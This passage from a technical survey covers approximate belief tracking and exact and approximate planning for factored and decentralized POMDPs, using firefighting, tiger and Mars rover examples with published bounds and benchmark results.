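$$\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\hat b)=\sum_s b(s)\ln\frac{b(s)}{\hat b(s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the beliefs agree and about 0.17 for the two houses. Among all beliefs that treat the clusters as independent, the product of the cluster marginals has the smallest divergence from the belief it replaces.

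The obvious worry is that small errors will pile up over hundreds of steps. They do not if the process is random enough to make its past states matter less and less. To quantify this, compare the distributions of the next state from two different current states. Their overlap is the probability they have in common, and the mixing rate $\eta$ is the smallest overlap for any pair:

$$\eta=\min_{s_1,s_2}\sum_{s'}\min\{\Pr(s'\mid s_1),\,\Pr(s'\mid s_2)\}$$

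The proof splits each transition into two stages. In the first, the process moves to a reset state with probability $\eta$ and otherwise stays where it is. In the second, it draws its next state. Boyen and Koller show that for any two beliefs, there is a second stage for which the two stages together change each belief exactly as the ordinary transition does. After the first stage, both beliefs give the reset state the same probability, so that state adds nothing to the divergence. The other states contribute $1-\eta$ times the old divergence. The second stage applies the same random rule to both beliefs, which cannot increase the divergence. Each transition therefore multiplies the divergence by at most $1-\eta$.

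Observations do not increase the divergence on average, though a particular one may. If dropping the correlations adds at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the expected divergence after any number of steps is at most

$$\varepsilon+(1-\eta)\varepsilon+(1-\eta)^2\varepsilon+\cdots=\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}.$$

An unlikely run of observations can still cause a large temporary error, which later transitions then reduce.

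The bound is uninformative if $\eta$ is zero, as it is for the street of houses. If no agent goes to a house and its neighbours are not burning, a fire level of 0 stays at 0 and a level of 2 stays at 2, so the two distributions do not overlap. But two agents at the same house put out its fire whatever its level, which removes any error about that house.

Mixing rates can also be far lower in large systems. A binary variable that flips with probability 0.05 has a mixing rate of 0.1, but 20 such variables have a joint rate of at most about $10^{-7}$, even if they are independent. Boyen and Koller prove a better result for an approximate belief whose clusters match the structure of the process. If every cluster has a mixing rate of at least $\eta$, depends on at most $r$ clusters and affects at most $q$, counting itself each time, then $(\eta/r)^q$ can replace the rate of the whole system. The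 result holds whatever correlations the true belief has.

They tested the method on a model of freeway traffic with ten variables in the belief. With two clusters of five, an update took 0.11 seconds instead of 1.72 for an exact update, and the divergence averaged 0.0007 over 1,000 steps. On a model of a water purification plant, updates were 31 times faster than exact ones, with an average divergence of 0.006. Clusters that shared some variables reduced the average divergence to 0.0015, and updates were still 13 times faster.

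The average error depended heavily on the choice of clusters. Dividing the traffic variables into four smaller clusters raised it to 0.015, and using three clusters that ignored the network's structure raised it to 0.13. The theory correctly predicted that the two clusters of five would do best, but its error bound is extremely loose. The computed mixing rate for those clusters was $4\times10^{-8}$, which makes the bound 25 million times the error of a single step.

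### From belief errors to bad decisions

The best action changes abruptly at certain beliefs. In the two-house example, it changes when the probability that both houses burn crosses 0.4. The true probability is 0.33, but the product gives 0.44, so using the product leads to the wrong action. If the crew cost 0.334, an error of 0.001 in the probability would be enough to change the decision.

How much a wrong choice costs is a separate question. Suppose plan $\alpha$ is best at the true belief $b$, but the controller chooses $\alpha'$ because it looks best at $\hat b$. Since $\alpha'$ is at least as good as $\alpha$ at $\hat b$, the loss satisfies

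$$\sum_s b(s)\big(\alpha(s)-\alpha'(s)\big)\;\le\;\sum_s \big(b(s)-\hat b(s)\big)\big(\alpha(s)-\alpha'(s)\big).$$

A small belief error therefore loses a lot of value only if the difference in value between the plans varies greatly from state to state, or if the controller makes such mistakes repeatedly. Sending the crew loses about 0.07, but the same error would lose 67 if the stakes were a thousand times higher.

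McAllester and Singh (1999, online 2013), in *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification*, turned Boyen and Koller's result into a bound on value. Their planner searches ahead from the simplified belief. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, its expected loss is at most

$$\delta+\frac{3R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\eta}},$$

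where $\delta$ is the error of the search itself. For processes that do not mix, they prove a bound that grows in proportion to the time elapsed.

This bound can be useless even when the belief is very accurate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, no policy can collect more than 20 in total discounted reward. But even if $\varepsilon/\eta$ were only 0.0007, the average divergence on the traffic model, the second term would be about 45.

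Poupart and Boutilier (2000, online 2013), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong criterion for choosing clusters. In their example, a faulty machine stamps two parts that are likely to be good or bad together, so treating them as independent causes a large belief error. If the later decisions about the two parts are separate, however, this error does not reduce the expected reward. Ignoring a much weaker correlation can reduce it substantially if an important decision depends on that correlation.

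Their method starts from a solved POMDP. For each plan, it finds the other plans that the controller might choose by mistake if certain correlations are dropped. If $B$ is the loss from the worst such mistake, the total loss over an infinite horizon is at most $B/(1-\gamma)$. To choose which correlations to keep, the method starts with complete independence and repeatedly adds back the correlation with the largest expected improvement, until it reaches a size limit or no mistake is possible. This can require solving many linear programs for every pair of plans. Poupart's follow-up, *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs* (2001, online 2013), describes searches that run up to 100 times faster. These searches give looser bounds, but the decisions were about as good in tests.

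### Factored beliefs for a team

In an MPOMDP, all the agents must maintain the same joint belief, or their actions may become uncoordinated. This normally requires sharing every observation at every step. *Efficient Offline Communication Policies for Factored Multiagent POMDPs* (Messias, Spaan and Lima, 2011) uses a factored belief to reduce this communication. Each agent tracks its beliefs about the clusters of state variables relevant to it and contacts the others only when those beliefs do not determine its action.

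The calculation starts from a finished MPOMDP value function. For each plan, it finds the highest and lowest values over all joint beliefs consistent with the agent's local belief. If one action's lowest value is at least as high as every alternative's highest, the agent can take that action without communicating. When the ranges overlap, linear programs compare the actions more closely and, if necessary, search for the smallest set of other clusters needed to choose between them. These steps run before execution for a sample of local beliefs, and during execution the agent looks up the sampled belief nearest its own.

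For example, suppose an agent should send an extra crew only if the probability that two houses are both burning is at least 0.4. If it knows only that house 1 burns with probability $p$, the probability that both burn is between 0 and $p$, so it can rule out sending the crew when $p$ is below 0.4. If $p$ is 2/3, it has to ask about house 2. If house 2 also burns with probability 2/3, the probability that both burn could still be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. Messias and colleagues rebuild the joint belief by multiplying the beliefs over each cluster. With the houses in separate clusters, this gives 4/9, so their team would send the crew even if the true probability were below 0.4.

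Messias and colleagues tested the method on three problems with two robots and at most 64 states. The robots communicated 44% to 89% as often as with full sharing, depending on the problem and horizon. With an infinite horizon, the reward fell by 3% and 5% on two problems where the robots pass packages to each other, and by 13% on one where they must take turns at a doorway. Agents may also need extra messages to keep their clusters up to date. The designer must choose the clusters.

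### Sampling some variables and calculating the rest

A particle filter represents a belief by a collection of sampled states, or particles, which preserves correlations but can require a huge number of samples when there are many variables. A Rao-Blackwellised filter samples only some variables, $x$, and gives each particle an exact distribution over the others, $y$. It relies on the identity

$$\Pr(x,y\mid \text{history})=\Pr(x\mid \text{history})\,\Pr(y\mid x,\text{history}).$$

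Two particles can represent the belief about the two houses exactly. In the first, with weight 2/3, house 1 is burning and house 2 is burning with probability 1/2. In the second, with weight 1/3, house 1 is safe and house 2 is certainly burning. This gives the correct probability that both burn, $2/3\times1/2=1/3$. Each particle stores only one number for house 2, but together the particles preserve the correlation between the houses.

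Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, use such a filter for a simulated robot that searches a building for victims. The filter samples the robot's path and, given that path, treats the landmarks as independent. For each landmark, it keeps a normal distribution over the position and a single probability that a victim is there. Each particle takes longer to update than in an ordinary filter, but this filter needs far fewer of them. About 50 particles gave nearly the best accuracy available, and an ordinary filter with 10,000 was less accurate than this one with 10.

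The planner searches a tree of possible futures and also avoids sampling the calculated variables. At each simulated step, it averages the reward and the observation over their distributions. With 100 simulations per decision, the robot collected about as much reward as an ordinary sampling planner with 1,500. The better filter was not the only reason, since a planner that used the same filter but sampled all the variables needed 500 simulations to do slightly better. However, averaging observations is an approximation, because the average of two very different readings may be a reading the sensor never produces.

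The method depends on calculating these averages. Lee and colleagues point out that this would be hard with a map made of many small cells, each either occupied or free. A laser reading depends on all the cells along the beam, and the number of combinations to average over grows exponentially with the number of cells. For a team with shared observations, the search tree would also have to branch on every joint action.

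### When a factored belief is exact

A belief remains an exact product under three conditions. The clusters must be independent at the start, each must evolve without regard to the others once the joint action is known, and each part of the observation must depend on only one cluster. Bayes' rule then works on every cluster $c$ separately:

$$b_c'(s_c')\;\propto\;\Pr(o_c\mid a,s_c')\sum_{s_c}\Pr(s_c'\mid s_c,a)\,b_c(s_c)$$

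A controller can sometimes still choose the best plan when its belief is wrong. If every plan's value is a sum of terms that each involve one cluster, correct marginals are enough to compare the plans, but dropping a correlation can make the marginals wrong at the next observation. Poupart and Boutilier give a weaker condition, which requires only that dropping the correlations never changes which plan the controller chooses.

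None of these methods carries over directly to agents with private observations. Exact POMDP planners branch on the joint observation, and the approximate filters update on it, but an agent that cannot communicate receives only its own part. Even if the belief factored exactly into one cluster of state variables per agent, the agents could still need to predict each other's actions. For example, two firefighters might watch independent houses but use a pump that works only when both of them start it.

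If a planner includes the other agent's history in the hidden state, it could make the problem smaller by ignoring the correlation between that history and the fire levels. But an agent that sees flames could then no longer infer that its teammate has probably seen them too.

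## How dependence spreads through time, and what exact planners can still use

Separated firefighters have no joint belief to act on, so a planner must choose a whole decision rule for each of them at every step. The local tables can make this easier if some agents' rules don't affect some parts of the reward. At the last step, for example, nothing agent 1 does can affect the reward for house 4. Its earlier actions can, because a fire it leaves burning may spread down the street. In their 2008 paper on locality of interaction, Oliehoek and colleagues worked out how these dependencies multiply over time and how a planner can use the independence that remains.

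### Tracing a reward backwards

The scope of a local term is the set of state variables and agents it depends on. The term can depend on an agent's history as well as its action.

The planner uses an operation called the scope backup to find all the state variables and actions of the previous step that affect a given set of state variables and observations. The operation follows the arrows of the two-stage network backwards from that set.

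The term for house 1 depends on two houses and one agent at the last step. One step earlier, it depends on three houses and two agents, because house 3 and agent 2 affect house 2. The planner also has to back up agent 1's latest observation, since the agent's last action may depend on it, but here that adds no houses or agents. Another step back, the scope covers the whole problem, because house 4 and agent 3 affect house 3.

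| Step | Scope of the term for house 1 | Scope of the term for house 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last | houses 1–2, agent 1 | houses 1–3, agents 1–2 |
| One before the last | houses 1–3, agents 1–2 | everything |
| Two before the last | everything | everything |

On a longer street, each step back adds one house and one agent on each side. The term for a house far from both ends covers $2k+3$ houses and $2k+2$ agents $k$ steps before the last. With ten firefighters and eleven houses, the term for the middle house covers the whole street four steps before the last, and the term for house 1 covers it nine steps before the last.

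An agent never drops out of a scope as the planner works backward in time, because its later actions may depend on everything it has done and seen. A state variable can drop out if its new value does not depend on its old one, as with a wind direction drawn afresh at every step.

### A sum of local values at every step

Suppose the joint policy $\pi$ is fixed. The expected total reward is then the sum of the expected rewards from each house, and the planner can calculate these separately. Let $\theta_e$ be the histories of the agents in the scope of term $e$. The value of that term from step $t$ onwards is

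$$Q_e^t(x_e,\theta_e,a_e)=R_e(x_e,a_e)+\sum_{x_e',\,o_e'}\Pr(x_e',o_e'\mid x_e,a_e)\;Q_e^{t+1}(x_e',\theta_e',a_e').$$

The primes mark the next step, where the scope may be smaller, and $a_e'$ is what the policy prescribes after the extended histories $\theta_e'$. The calculation starts from the last step, where $Q_e$ is simply the reward term. The value of the whole policy from step $t$ is

$$V^t(\pi)=\sum_e\sum_{x_e,\,\theta_e}\Pr(x_e,\theta_e\mid b^0,\pi)\;Q_e^t\big(x_e,\theta_e,\pi(\theta_e)\big).$$

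This decomposition needs only an additive reward, and it holds at every step. It stops being useful once every scope contains every agent.

The formula also uses the probabilities of local states and histories. These can be intractable to calculate when many state variables are correlated, so Oliehoek and colleagues consider only problems where exact calculation is feasible.

Earlier work defined locality of interaction for whole policies, in models where the agents cannot affect one another's states or observations, so the scopes never grow. In the general case, the property holds only within a step. If agent 1 changes its rule for the last step, the terms for houses 3 and 4 at that step stay the same, but changing its rule for an earlier step may alter them.

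### The last step as a game

Suppose the planner has fixed the rules for every step except the last. It can compute how likely each combination of private histories is, and it needs one more rule for each agent. Choosing these last rules is a Bayesian game, a one-shot problem in which each player has private information, called its type, and chooses an action for every type it might have. Here, each agent's type is its private history. The game is called a collaborative graphical Bayesian game, collaborative because all the agents receive the same payoff and graphical because that payoff is a sum of local terms.

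The interaction graph has the agents as nodes and an edge for each local term. At the last step, the term for house 2 links agents 1 and 2, and the term for house 3 links agents 2 and 3. No term links agents 1 and 3, so the graph is a chain. One step earlier, the terms for houses 2 and 3 each link all three agents.

The 2008 paper gives the payoffs for the last step of a two-step problem in which the agents first went to houses 1, 2 and 4. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both saw flames. If agent 2 stays at house 2, agent 1 should stay at house 1, because the expected rewards for houses 1 and 2 then total −0.80, compared with −1.10 if agent 1 moves to house 2. If agent 2 moves to house 3, agent 1 should move to house 2, because the total is then −1.65, compared with −1.85 if agent 1 stays. Agent 3's choice affects neither comparison.

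### Variable elimination

Variable elimination, also known as non-serial dynamic programming, exploits such gaps in the graph to find an exact optimum. Let $\beta_i$ be agent $i$'s rule for the last step and $V_e$ the expected value of the term for house $e$. The planner has to find

$$\max_{\beta_1,\beta_2,\beta_3}\big[V_1(\beta_1)+V_2(\beta_1,\beta_2)+V_3(\beta_2,\beta_3)+V_4(\beta_3)\big].$$

At the last of four steps, each agent has 256 possible rules, so comparing every combination means evaluating $256^3$, or 16,777,216, joint rules. Variable elimination starts by finding agent 1's best reply to each rule of agent 2:

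$$f_1(\beta_2)=\max_{\beta_1}\big[V_1(\beta_1)+V_2(\beta_1,\beta_2)\big]$$

Eliminating agent 1 this way takes $256^2=65{,}536$ evaluations and leaves a table of 256 numbers. The planner eliminates agent 3 the same way to get $f_3(\beta_2)$, then chooses the rule for agent 2 that maximises $f_1+f_3$ and looks up the other two agents' best replies. This gives the same result as before with 131,328 evaluations in total, about 128 times fewer.

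The elimination order affects the amount of computation. Eliminating agent 2 first would mean finding its best reply to every pair of rules for agents 1 and 3, which again takes $256^3$ evaluations. The induced width $w$ of an order is the largest number of agents in any function that the eliminations create, and the induced width of a graph is the smallest value that any order achieves. A chain has induced width 1, a ring has 2, and a graph that links every pair of its $n$ agents has $n-1$. Finding the best order is NP-complete (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, 2011, *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games*), so planners rely on heuristics.

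With $|A_i|$ actions and $|O_i|$ observations per agent, the two methods take time

$$O\big(|A_i|^{\,n|O_i|^{h-1}}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad O\big(n\,|A_i|^{\,(w+1)|O_i|^{h-1}}\big).$$

The second formula in the 2008 paper uses $w$ instead of $w+1$, which is correct if $w$ also counts the agent that the planner is eliminating.

For ten firefighters in a row, the four-step problem has about $1.2\times10^{24}$ joint rules for the last step, but elimination needs only about 590,000 evaluations. The number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of histories, though no longer with the number of agents. With a fifth step, each agent has 65,536 rules, so the planner must evaluate about 4.3 billion combinations for each neighbouring pair.

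### An exact representation and its catch

The same construction works at earlier steps if the payoffs include future rewards. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that if the payoffs come from the value function of an optimal joint policy, then solving a factored Dec-POMDP as a series of these games, from the first step to the last, produces an optimal joint policy.

The planner does not have this value function in advance. The value of a choice at the first step depends on the rules the agents will follow later, but the best later rules depend on how likely each history is, which in turn depends on the choice at the first step. The last step is an exception because no rewards follow it, so its payoffs are just the expected immediate rewards.

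Oliehoek and colleagues therefore used the graph only at the last step. For the earlier steps they used multi-agent A*, which searches through partial policies that specify the agents' rules up to some step. For each partial policy, it computes an upper bound on the value of any completion. In their tests, they computed this bound by assuming that the agents learn one another's observations one step late. The search extends the partial policy with the highest bound and discards those that cannot beat the best complete policy found so far. When only the last step remains, variable elimination chooses the rules for that step.

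| Horizon | Value of the optimal policy | Ordinary search, seconds | With variable elimination, seconds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | −5.21 | at most 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −6.65 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −7.46 | 4,834.07 | 12.67 |

At horizon 4, the new method was about 380 times faster and found a policy with the same optimal value. At horizon 3 it was slower, because the last step has only 4,096 joint rules and setting up the graphical game takes longer than comparing them.

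This was the only problem they tested, and the gain would be hard to repeat at longer horizons. With five steps, the fourth is no longer the last, and it has 16,777,216 joint rules for each partial policy. Its interaction graph links all the agents, so variable elimination cannot help there. Using the structure of the last step therefore postpones the combinatorial explosion by about one step.

### Independence between private histories

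Variable elimination treats a rule as one choice out of 256, but a rule really consists of eight choices between two actions, one for each history. Only one of an agent's histories actually occurs. The action planned for agent 1 after it has seen flames three times therefore makes no difference in the cases where it has seen anything else. The expected payoff is a sum over local combinations of histories,

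$$\sum_e\sum_{\theta_e}\Pr(\theta_e)\,u_e\big(\theta_e,\beta_e(\theta_e)\big),$$

where $u_e$ is the local payoff, and each choice of action appears in only some of the terms. The 2011 paper calls this type independence. The histories themselves are usually correlated, since agents that watch the same fire tend to see similar things.

This gives a much smaller description of the game. For the last of four steps, the planner can fold the terms for houses 1 and 4 into those for houses 2 and 3, which leaves two local payoffs with 64 pairs of histories each. Each pair of histories needs four numbers, one for each pair of actions, so 512 numbers replace two tables of 65,536.

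Part of the saving carries over to variable elimination. For a fixed rule of agent 2, the planner can choose agent 1's action after each history separately. With two actions to compare for each of eight histories, finding the best replies to all 256 rules takes $256 \times 8 \times 2 = 4{,}096$ evaluations instead of 65,536. But agent 1 does not know which history agent 2 has had, so each of its choices depends on agent 2's actions after all eight. Eliminating one such choice creates a table with $2^8=256$ entries. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the induced width of the more detailed graph is always at least the number of histories per agent, so elimination still takes time exponential in that number.

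They turned instead to max-plus, an algorithm that passes messages between the choices and the payoff terms. Each message estimates, for every action, how much payoff one part of the graph can contribute. A round of messages takes time polynomial in the number of histories and exponential only in the number of agents per local payoff. Max-plus is guaranteed to find the optimum only on graphs without cycles, and the graphs of these games generally have cycles. In experiments on random games with growing numbers of histories, it still reached the optimal value, while the other approximate methods did worse. Later planners use these games for much larger teams, but their solutions may not be optimal.

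### Planning on occupancy states

A planner can break the circularity in the exactness theorem by giving up the search for values of individual histories. It plans instead on the occupancy state, the joint probability distribution over the current state and all the agents' histories:

$$\sigma_t(s,\theta)=\Pr(s_t=s,\;\theta_t=\theta\mid b^0,\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is a joint history and $\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{t-1}$ are the joint decision rules chosen so far. A joint belief describes the state after one joint history, whereas an occupancy state covers every joint history that could have occurred. In the two-agent tiger problem, the occupancy state has eight entries after both agents listen once. One entry is the probability that the tiger is on the left and both agents hear it there, which is $0.5\times0.85^2$, or about 0.361. Another is the probability that it is on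 the left but both hear it on the right, which is about 0.011.

Given a joint rule $\delta_t$, the next occupancy state is

$$\sigma_{t+1}\big(s',(\theta,a,o)\big)=\Pr(o\mid a,s')\sum_s\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\sigma_t(s,\theta),\qquad a=\delta_t(\theta).$$

This is Bayes' rule without the division, because the planner does not condition on what the agents observe. It can compute the result before anyone has acted. The optimal value function then satisfies a recursion with no sum over observations:

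$$V^t(\sigma)=\max_{\delta}\Big[\sum_{s,\theta}\sigma(s,\theta)\,R\big(s,\delta(\theta)\big)+V^{t+1}(\sigma')\Big]$$

A Dec-POMDP thus becomes a deterministic MDP whose states are probability distributions and whose actions are joint decision rules. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) credits this formulation to work by Dibangoye and others. As in a POMDP, the value function is the maximum of a set of linear functions, so a value computed at one occupancy state gives a lower bound at all the others.

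The idea also works for two-player zero-sum games. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) uses it to restore a recursion of this kind and identifies the very large decision space as the remaining difficulty.

That space is large for teams too. At the fourth step of the firefighting problem, the occupancy state has up to $81\times512=41{,}472$ entries, and the planner must choose among 16,777,216 joint rules. Peralez and colleagues simplify this choice by selecting one agent's rule at a time. After choosing agent 1's rule, the planner updates the distribution to include agent 1's action and moves on to agent 2. The planning problem then has $n$ times as many steps, but the agents still act simultaneously when they carry out the plan. If one linear function estimates the future value, the planner can pick the best action for each of the current agent's histories separately,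 for the same reason that type independence holds. An update then takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear functions. Earlier methods solved an integer program for each update or, in the worst case, listed every joint rule. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) proves that occupancy states updated one agent at a time are also sufficient for zero-sum games.

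The occupancy state still grows exponentially with the horizon. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens even if actions and sensors are perfectly predictable, because an uncertain initial state can lead to many different observation sequences. The paper's planner avoids occupancy states and improves one agent's policy at a time until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, which may not be the team's best plan. The test problems built for it have millions of states.

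### How far exact solvers reach

According to *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007), exact planners at the time were limited to two agents, fewer than four steps, and at most three actions and observations per agent. The paper's method solved the four-step tiger problem, which had previously taken hours, in 72 seconds.

The leading exact solver is now RS-MAA*, a version of multi-agent A* that Koops, Jansen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\* for Dec-POMDPs*. It chooses actions one at a time, each for one agent after one history. At the fourth step of the firefighting problem, each partial policy would have two extensions instead of 16,777,216, but the search would need 24 choices to complete the step.

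RS-MAA* also merges histories when this loses no value. If two agents facing the tiger only listen, hearing left then right is equivalent to hearing right then left, because both histories give the same probabilities for the tiger's position and for what the other agent has heard. An agent that has listened $t$ times therefore has $t+1$ cases to plan for instead of $2^t$. When Koops and colleagues switched merging off, the program ran out of memory at seven steps.

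The solver computes its upper bounds by assuming that the agents share their observations once, early on, and then continue separately. This leaves a set of shorter Dec-POMDPs, which it solves recursively. It can stop a recursive call early because the highest bound among the open nodes of an unfinished search is a valid upper bound.

Koops and colleagues compared RS-MAA* with the previous best exact solver, giving each an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the longest horizon each solved.

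| Problem | Previous solver | RS-MAA* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two-agent tiger | 6 | 12 |
| Firefighting, three houses | 7 | 6 |
| Firefighting, four houses | 3 | 4 |
| Box pushing | 4 | 4 |
| Mars rovers | 4 | 9 |
| Recycling robots | 80 | 1,500 |

Exact solvers can plan so many steps ahead in the recycling problem because the number of merged histories stays constant over time. In the three-house problem, histories don't merge this way at five steps, and the older solver does better. The box-pushing result depends on the settings. With a tighter bound, RS-MAA* solved the five-step problem in six seconds.

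*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) still describes RS-MAA* as the state of the art among exact solvers. In the paper's tests, RS-MAA* took 271 seconds to solve the ten-step tiger problem, with a value of 15.2. When the agents could share everything, planning took less than a second and the value was 60.5. The paper's own algorithm extends RS-MAA* to teams that can communicate some of the time.

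The solver by Peralez and colleagues reaches further, planning up to 100 steps for two agents and ten steps for as many as seven, but without proof that its plans are optimal. The method is guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the optimum only if it runs long enough, and each run lasted at most an hour. Its best plan for 20 steps of the tiger problem was worth 30.37, which cannot be optimal. RS-MAA*'s exact values for 12 and 8 steps are 20.76 and 12.22, which add up to 32.98. A team could follow the 12-step plan, forget what it had heard, and then follow either the 8-step plan or its mirror image with left and right swapped. At least one of these choices would earn 32.98 or more in total.

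Planners that give up exactness can still limit how much value they might lose. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, limit each agent's memory to its most recent observations and keep only some of the partial policies. They also compute an upper bound on the best achievable value by assuming that the agents learn the true state at regular intervals. For box pushing with horizons of up to 100 steps, their plans were within 1% of this bound. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, also limit memory. Their method converges to a local optimum in time polynomial in the size of the model, and on several benchmarks it came close to the best known values.

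RS-MAA* and the solver by Peralez and colleagues both treat the state as a single discrete variable. Their progress comes from exploiting the structure of histories and decision rules, and they do not use local transition tables or additive rewards.

Additive rewards allow a smaller summary at the last step. To evaluate the four firefighting terms, a planner needs only the joint probabilities of the houses and histories in each term's scope, which is 3,600 numbers instead of the 41,472 in the full occupancy state. But to calculate the probabilities for houses 1 and 2 and agent 1's history, it needs those for three houses and two agents' histories one step earlier, and for the whole street two steps earlier.

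## Agents whose states and observations are independent

In the street of houses example, the scopes of the local terms grow because fires spread. The scopes stay small if no agent can affect another's state or observations. If the rewards are also separate, a planner can plan for each agent separately.

### Complete separation

Suppose the state consists of a local state $s_i$ for each agent, and the model satisfies

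$$\Pr(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i\Pr(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i),\qquad \Pr(o\mid a,s')=\prod_i\Pr(o_i\mid a_i,s_i'),\qquad R(s,a)=\sum_i R_i(s_i,a_i).$$

When a problem has transition independence, observation independence and a reward that is a sum of single-agent rewards, the best policies for each agent on its own together form an optimal joint policy for separated agents.

The proof follows one agent through time. Let $\mu_i^t(s_i,\theta_i)$ be the probability that agent $i$ is in local state $s_i$ with history $\theta_i$ at step $t$. Its policy $\pi_i$ gives the action $a_i=\pi_i(\theta_i)$, so

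$$\mu_i^{t+1}\big(s_i',(\theta_i,a_i,o_i)\big)=\Pr(o_i\mid a_i,s_i')\sum_{s_i}\Pr(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\,\mu_i^t(s_i,\theta_i).$$

No other agent's state, action or policy appears in this equation. By induction, $\mu_i$ depends only on $\pi_i$ and the starting distribution of $s_i$, and so does the agent's expected total reward $V_i(\pi_i)$. The team's value is the sum of these, and each term has its own policy to choose:

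$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\sum_i V_i(\pi_i)=\sum_i\max_{\pi_i}V_i(\pi_i).$$

For ten agents with 20 local states each, the planner solves ten 20-state problems instead of one problem with about 10 trillion states. Each smaller problem is an MDP if the agent sees its own local state, and a POMDP if not.

The proof doesn't require the agents' starting states to be independent. Suppose two agents in separate rooms each face a pair of doors, and the two tigers are always on the same side. For each agent, the reward is −1 for listening, 10 for opening its treasure door and −100 for opening its tiger's door. With two steps, an agent that has heard one growl would expect to lose 6.5 by opening a door, so it listens again. Both agents do this, for a total of −4, which is the best any pair of separate policies can do. They can't use the correlation between the tigers because neither agent hears the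 other's growl. A central controller that hears both growls could use each as evidence about both tigers. It would open both likely treasure doors whenever the growls agreed, for an expected total of about 7.4.

Random events that affect several agents at once are also harmless, because the proof uses only the probabilities of each agent's own next state and observation. Suppose two firefighters each guard one house, and gusts of wind fan both fires or neither. The planner can ignore this correlation as long as each gust is independent of the earlier ones.

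In *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004) define reward independence more broadly, allowing the team's reward to be any function of the local rewards that rises whenever one of them rises. This is too broad when outcomes are random. If the team receives the sum of the cubes of the local rewards, an even chance of 0 or 10 contributes 500 on average, while a certain 6 contributes only 216. An agent planning alone would still take the 6, because the gamble's average local reward is only 5. Using the sum of the local rewards as the team's reward avoids the problem.

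### Removing one condition at a time

When rewards are not additive, a planner may have to choose the agents' actions together. For example, two agents each press a red or a blue button, and the team earns 1 if the colours match. Neither colour is better for either agent alone, so a planner that treats the agents separately may give them different colours.

Without transition independence, an agent may need to take an action that only helps another agent. Suppose agent 1 gets a reward of -1 for unlocking a gate, and agent 2 gets a reward of 10 if it goes through. A plan that considers only agent 1's reward leaves the gate locked, so the team gets 0 instead of 9. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives an example in which two rovers push the same obstacle from opposite sides, and where each ends up depends on what the other does.

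Observation independence can fail even if no agent can change another's state. Suppose agent 2 gains 10 behind one door and loses 10 behind the other, and agent 1 can give up 1 to switch on a lamp that shows agent 2 which door is which. Again, the agents earn 0 instead of 9 if they plan separately. Goldman and Zilberstein give the similar example of a rover whose flashlight affects what another rover sees. A message is also an observation that depends on another agent's action, so observation independence rules out communication.

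### Independent rovers with a joint reward

Becker and colleagues keep the independence of transitions and observations but let rewards interact. In their main example, Mars rovers that cannot communicate explore neighbouring areas, and some sites lie on a border where two rovers can collect data. The second set of data may be partly redundant, or it may make the first more valuable, as when two pictures of a rock allow a 3D model.

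They also assume that the agents' observations together reveal the exact state, which makes the problem a Dec-MDP. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that each agent then sees its own local state exactly, because the other agents' observations carry no information about it. An agent also doesn't need to remember its history. Once the planner has fixed the other agents' policies, an agent can't learn anything about their states from its own past, and its future depends only on its current state and action. A policy can therefore be a table with one action for each local state and time step.

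Such a table is small, but many different ones are possible. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, a rover had 50 local states, which included the time left in the day, and in each it chose between collecting data and skipping the site. This gives $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, policies for one rover and about $10^{30}$ joint policies for two.

The coverage-set algorithm avoids listing them. It describes the interactions through events, such as "rover 1 collects data at site 4", each of which can happen at most once. If both rovers complete their parts of interaction $k$, written $E_k^1$ and $E_k^2$, the team receives an extra reward $c_k$, which may be negative. The value of a joint policy is

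$$V(\pi_1,\pi_2)=V_1(\pi_1)+V_2(\pi_2)+\sum_k c_k\,\Pr(E_k^1\mid\pi_1)\,\Pr(E_k^2\mid\pi_2).$$

The probabilities multiply because the rovers' histories are independent. The histories are no longer independent if the starting states are correlated or if the same random weather affects both rovers. Goldman and Zilberstein exclude random shared features from their analysis for this kind of reason, but a shared clock does not break independence.

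Rover 2's policy affects rover 1's planning problem only through the probabilities $x_k=\Pr(E_k^2\mid\pi_2)$. If these are known, rover 1 faces an ordinary MDP in which event $E_k^1$ earns an extra $c_kx_k$. The value of any fixed policy for rover 1 is a linear function of the $x_k$, so a policy that is best at two points is also best everywhere on the line segment between them. The planner can therefore find the coverage set, which contains every policy that could be a best response, by checking finitely many points.

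Suppose each rover has time for one site. A visit to the shared site is worth 6, but if both rovers go there, the team gets 9 instead of 12. Rover 1's private site is worth 4 and rover 2's is worth 5. If rover 2 goes to the shared site with probability $x$, rover 1 adds $6-3x$ to the team's expected reward by going there.

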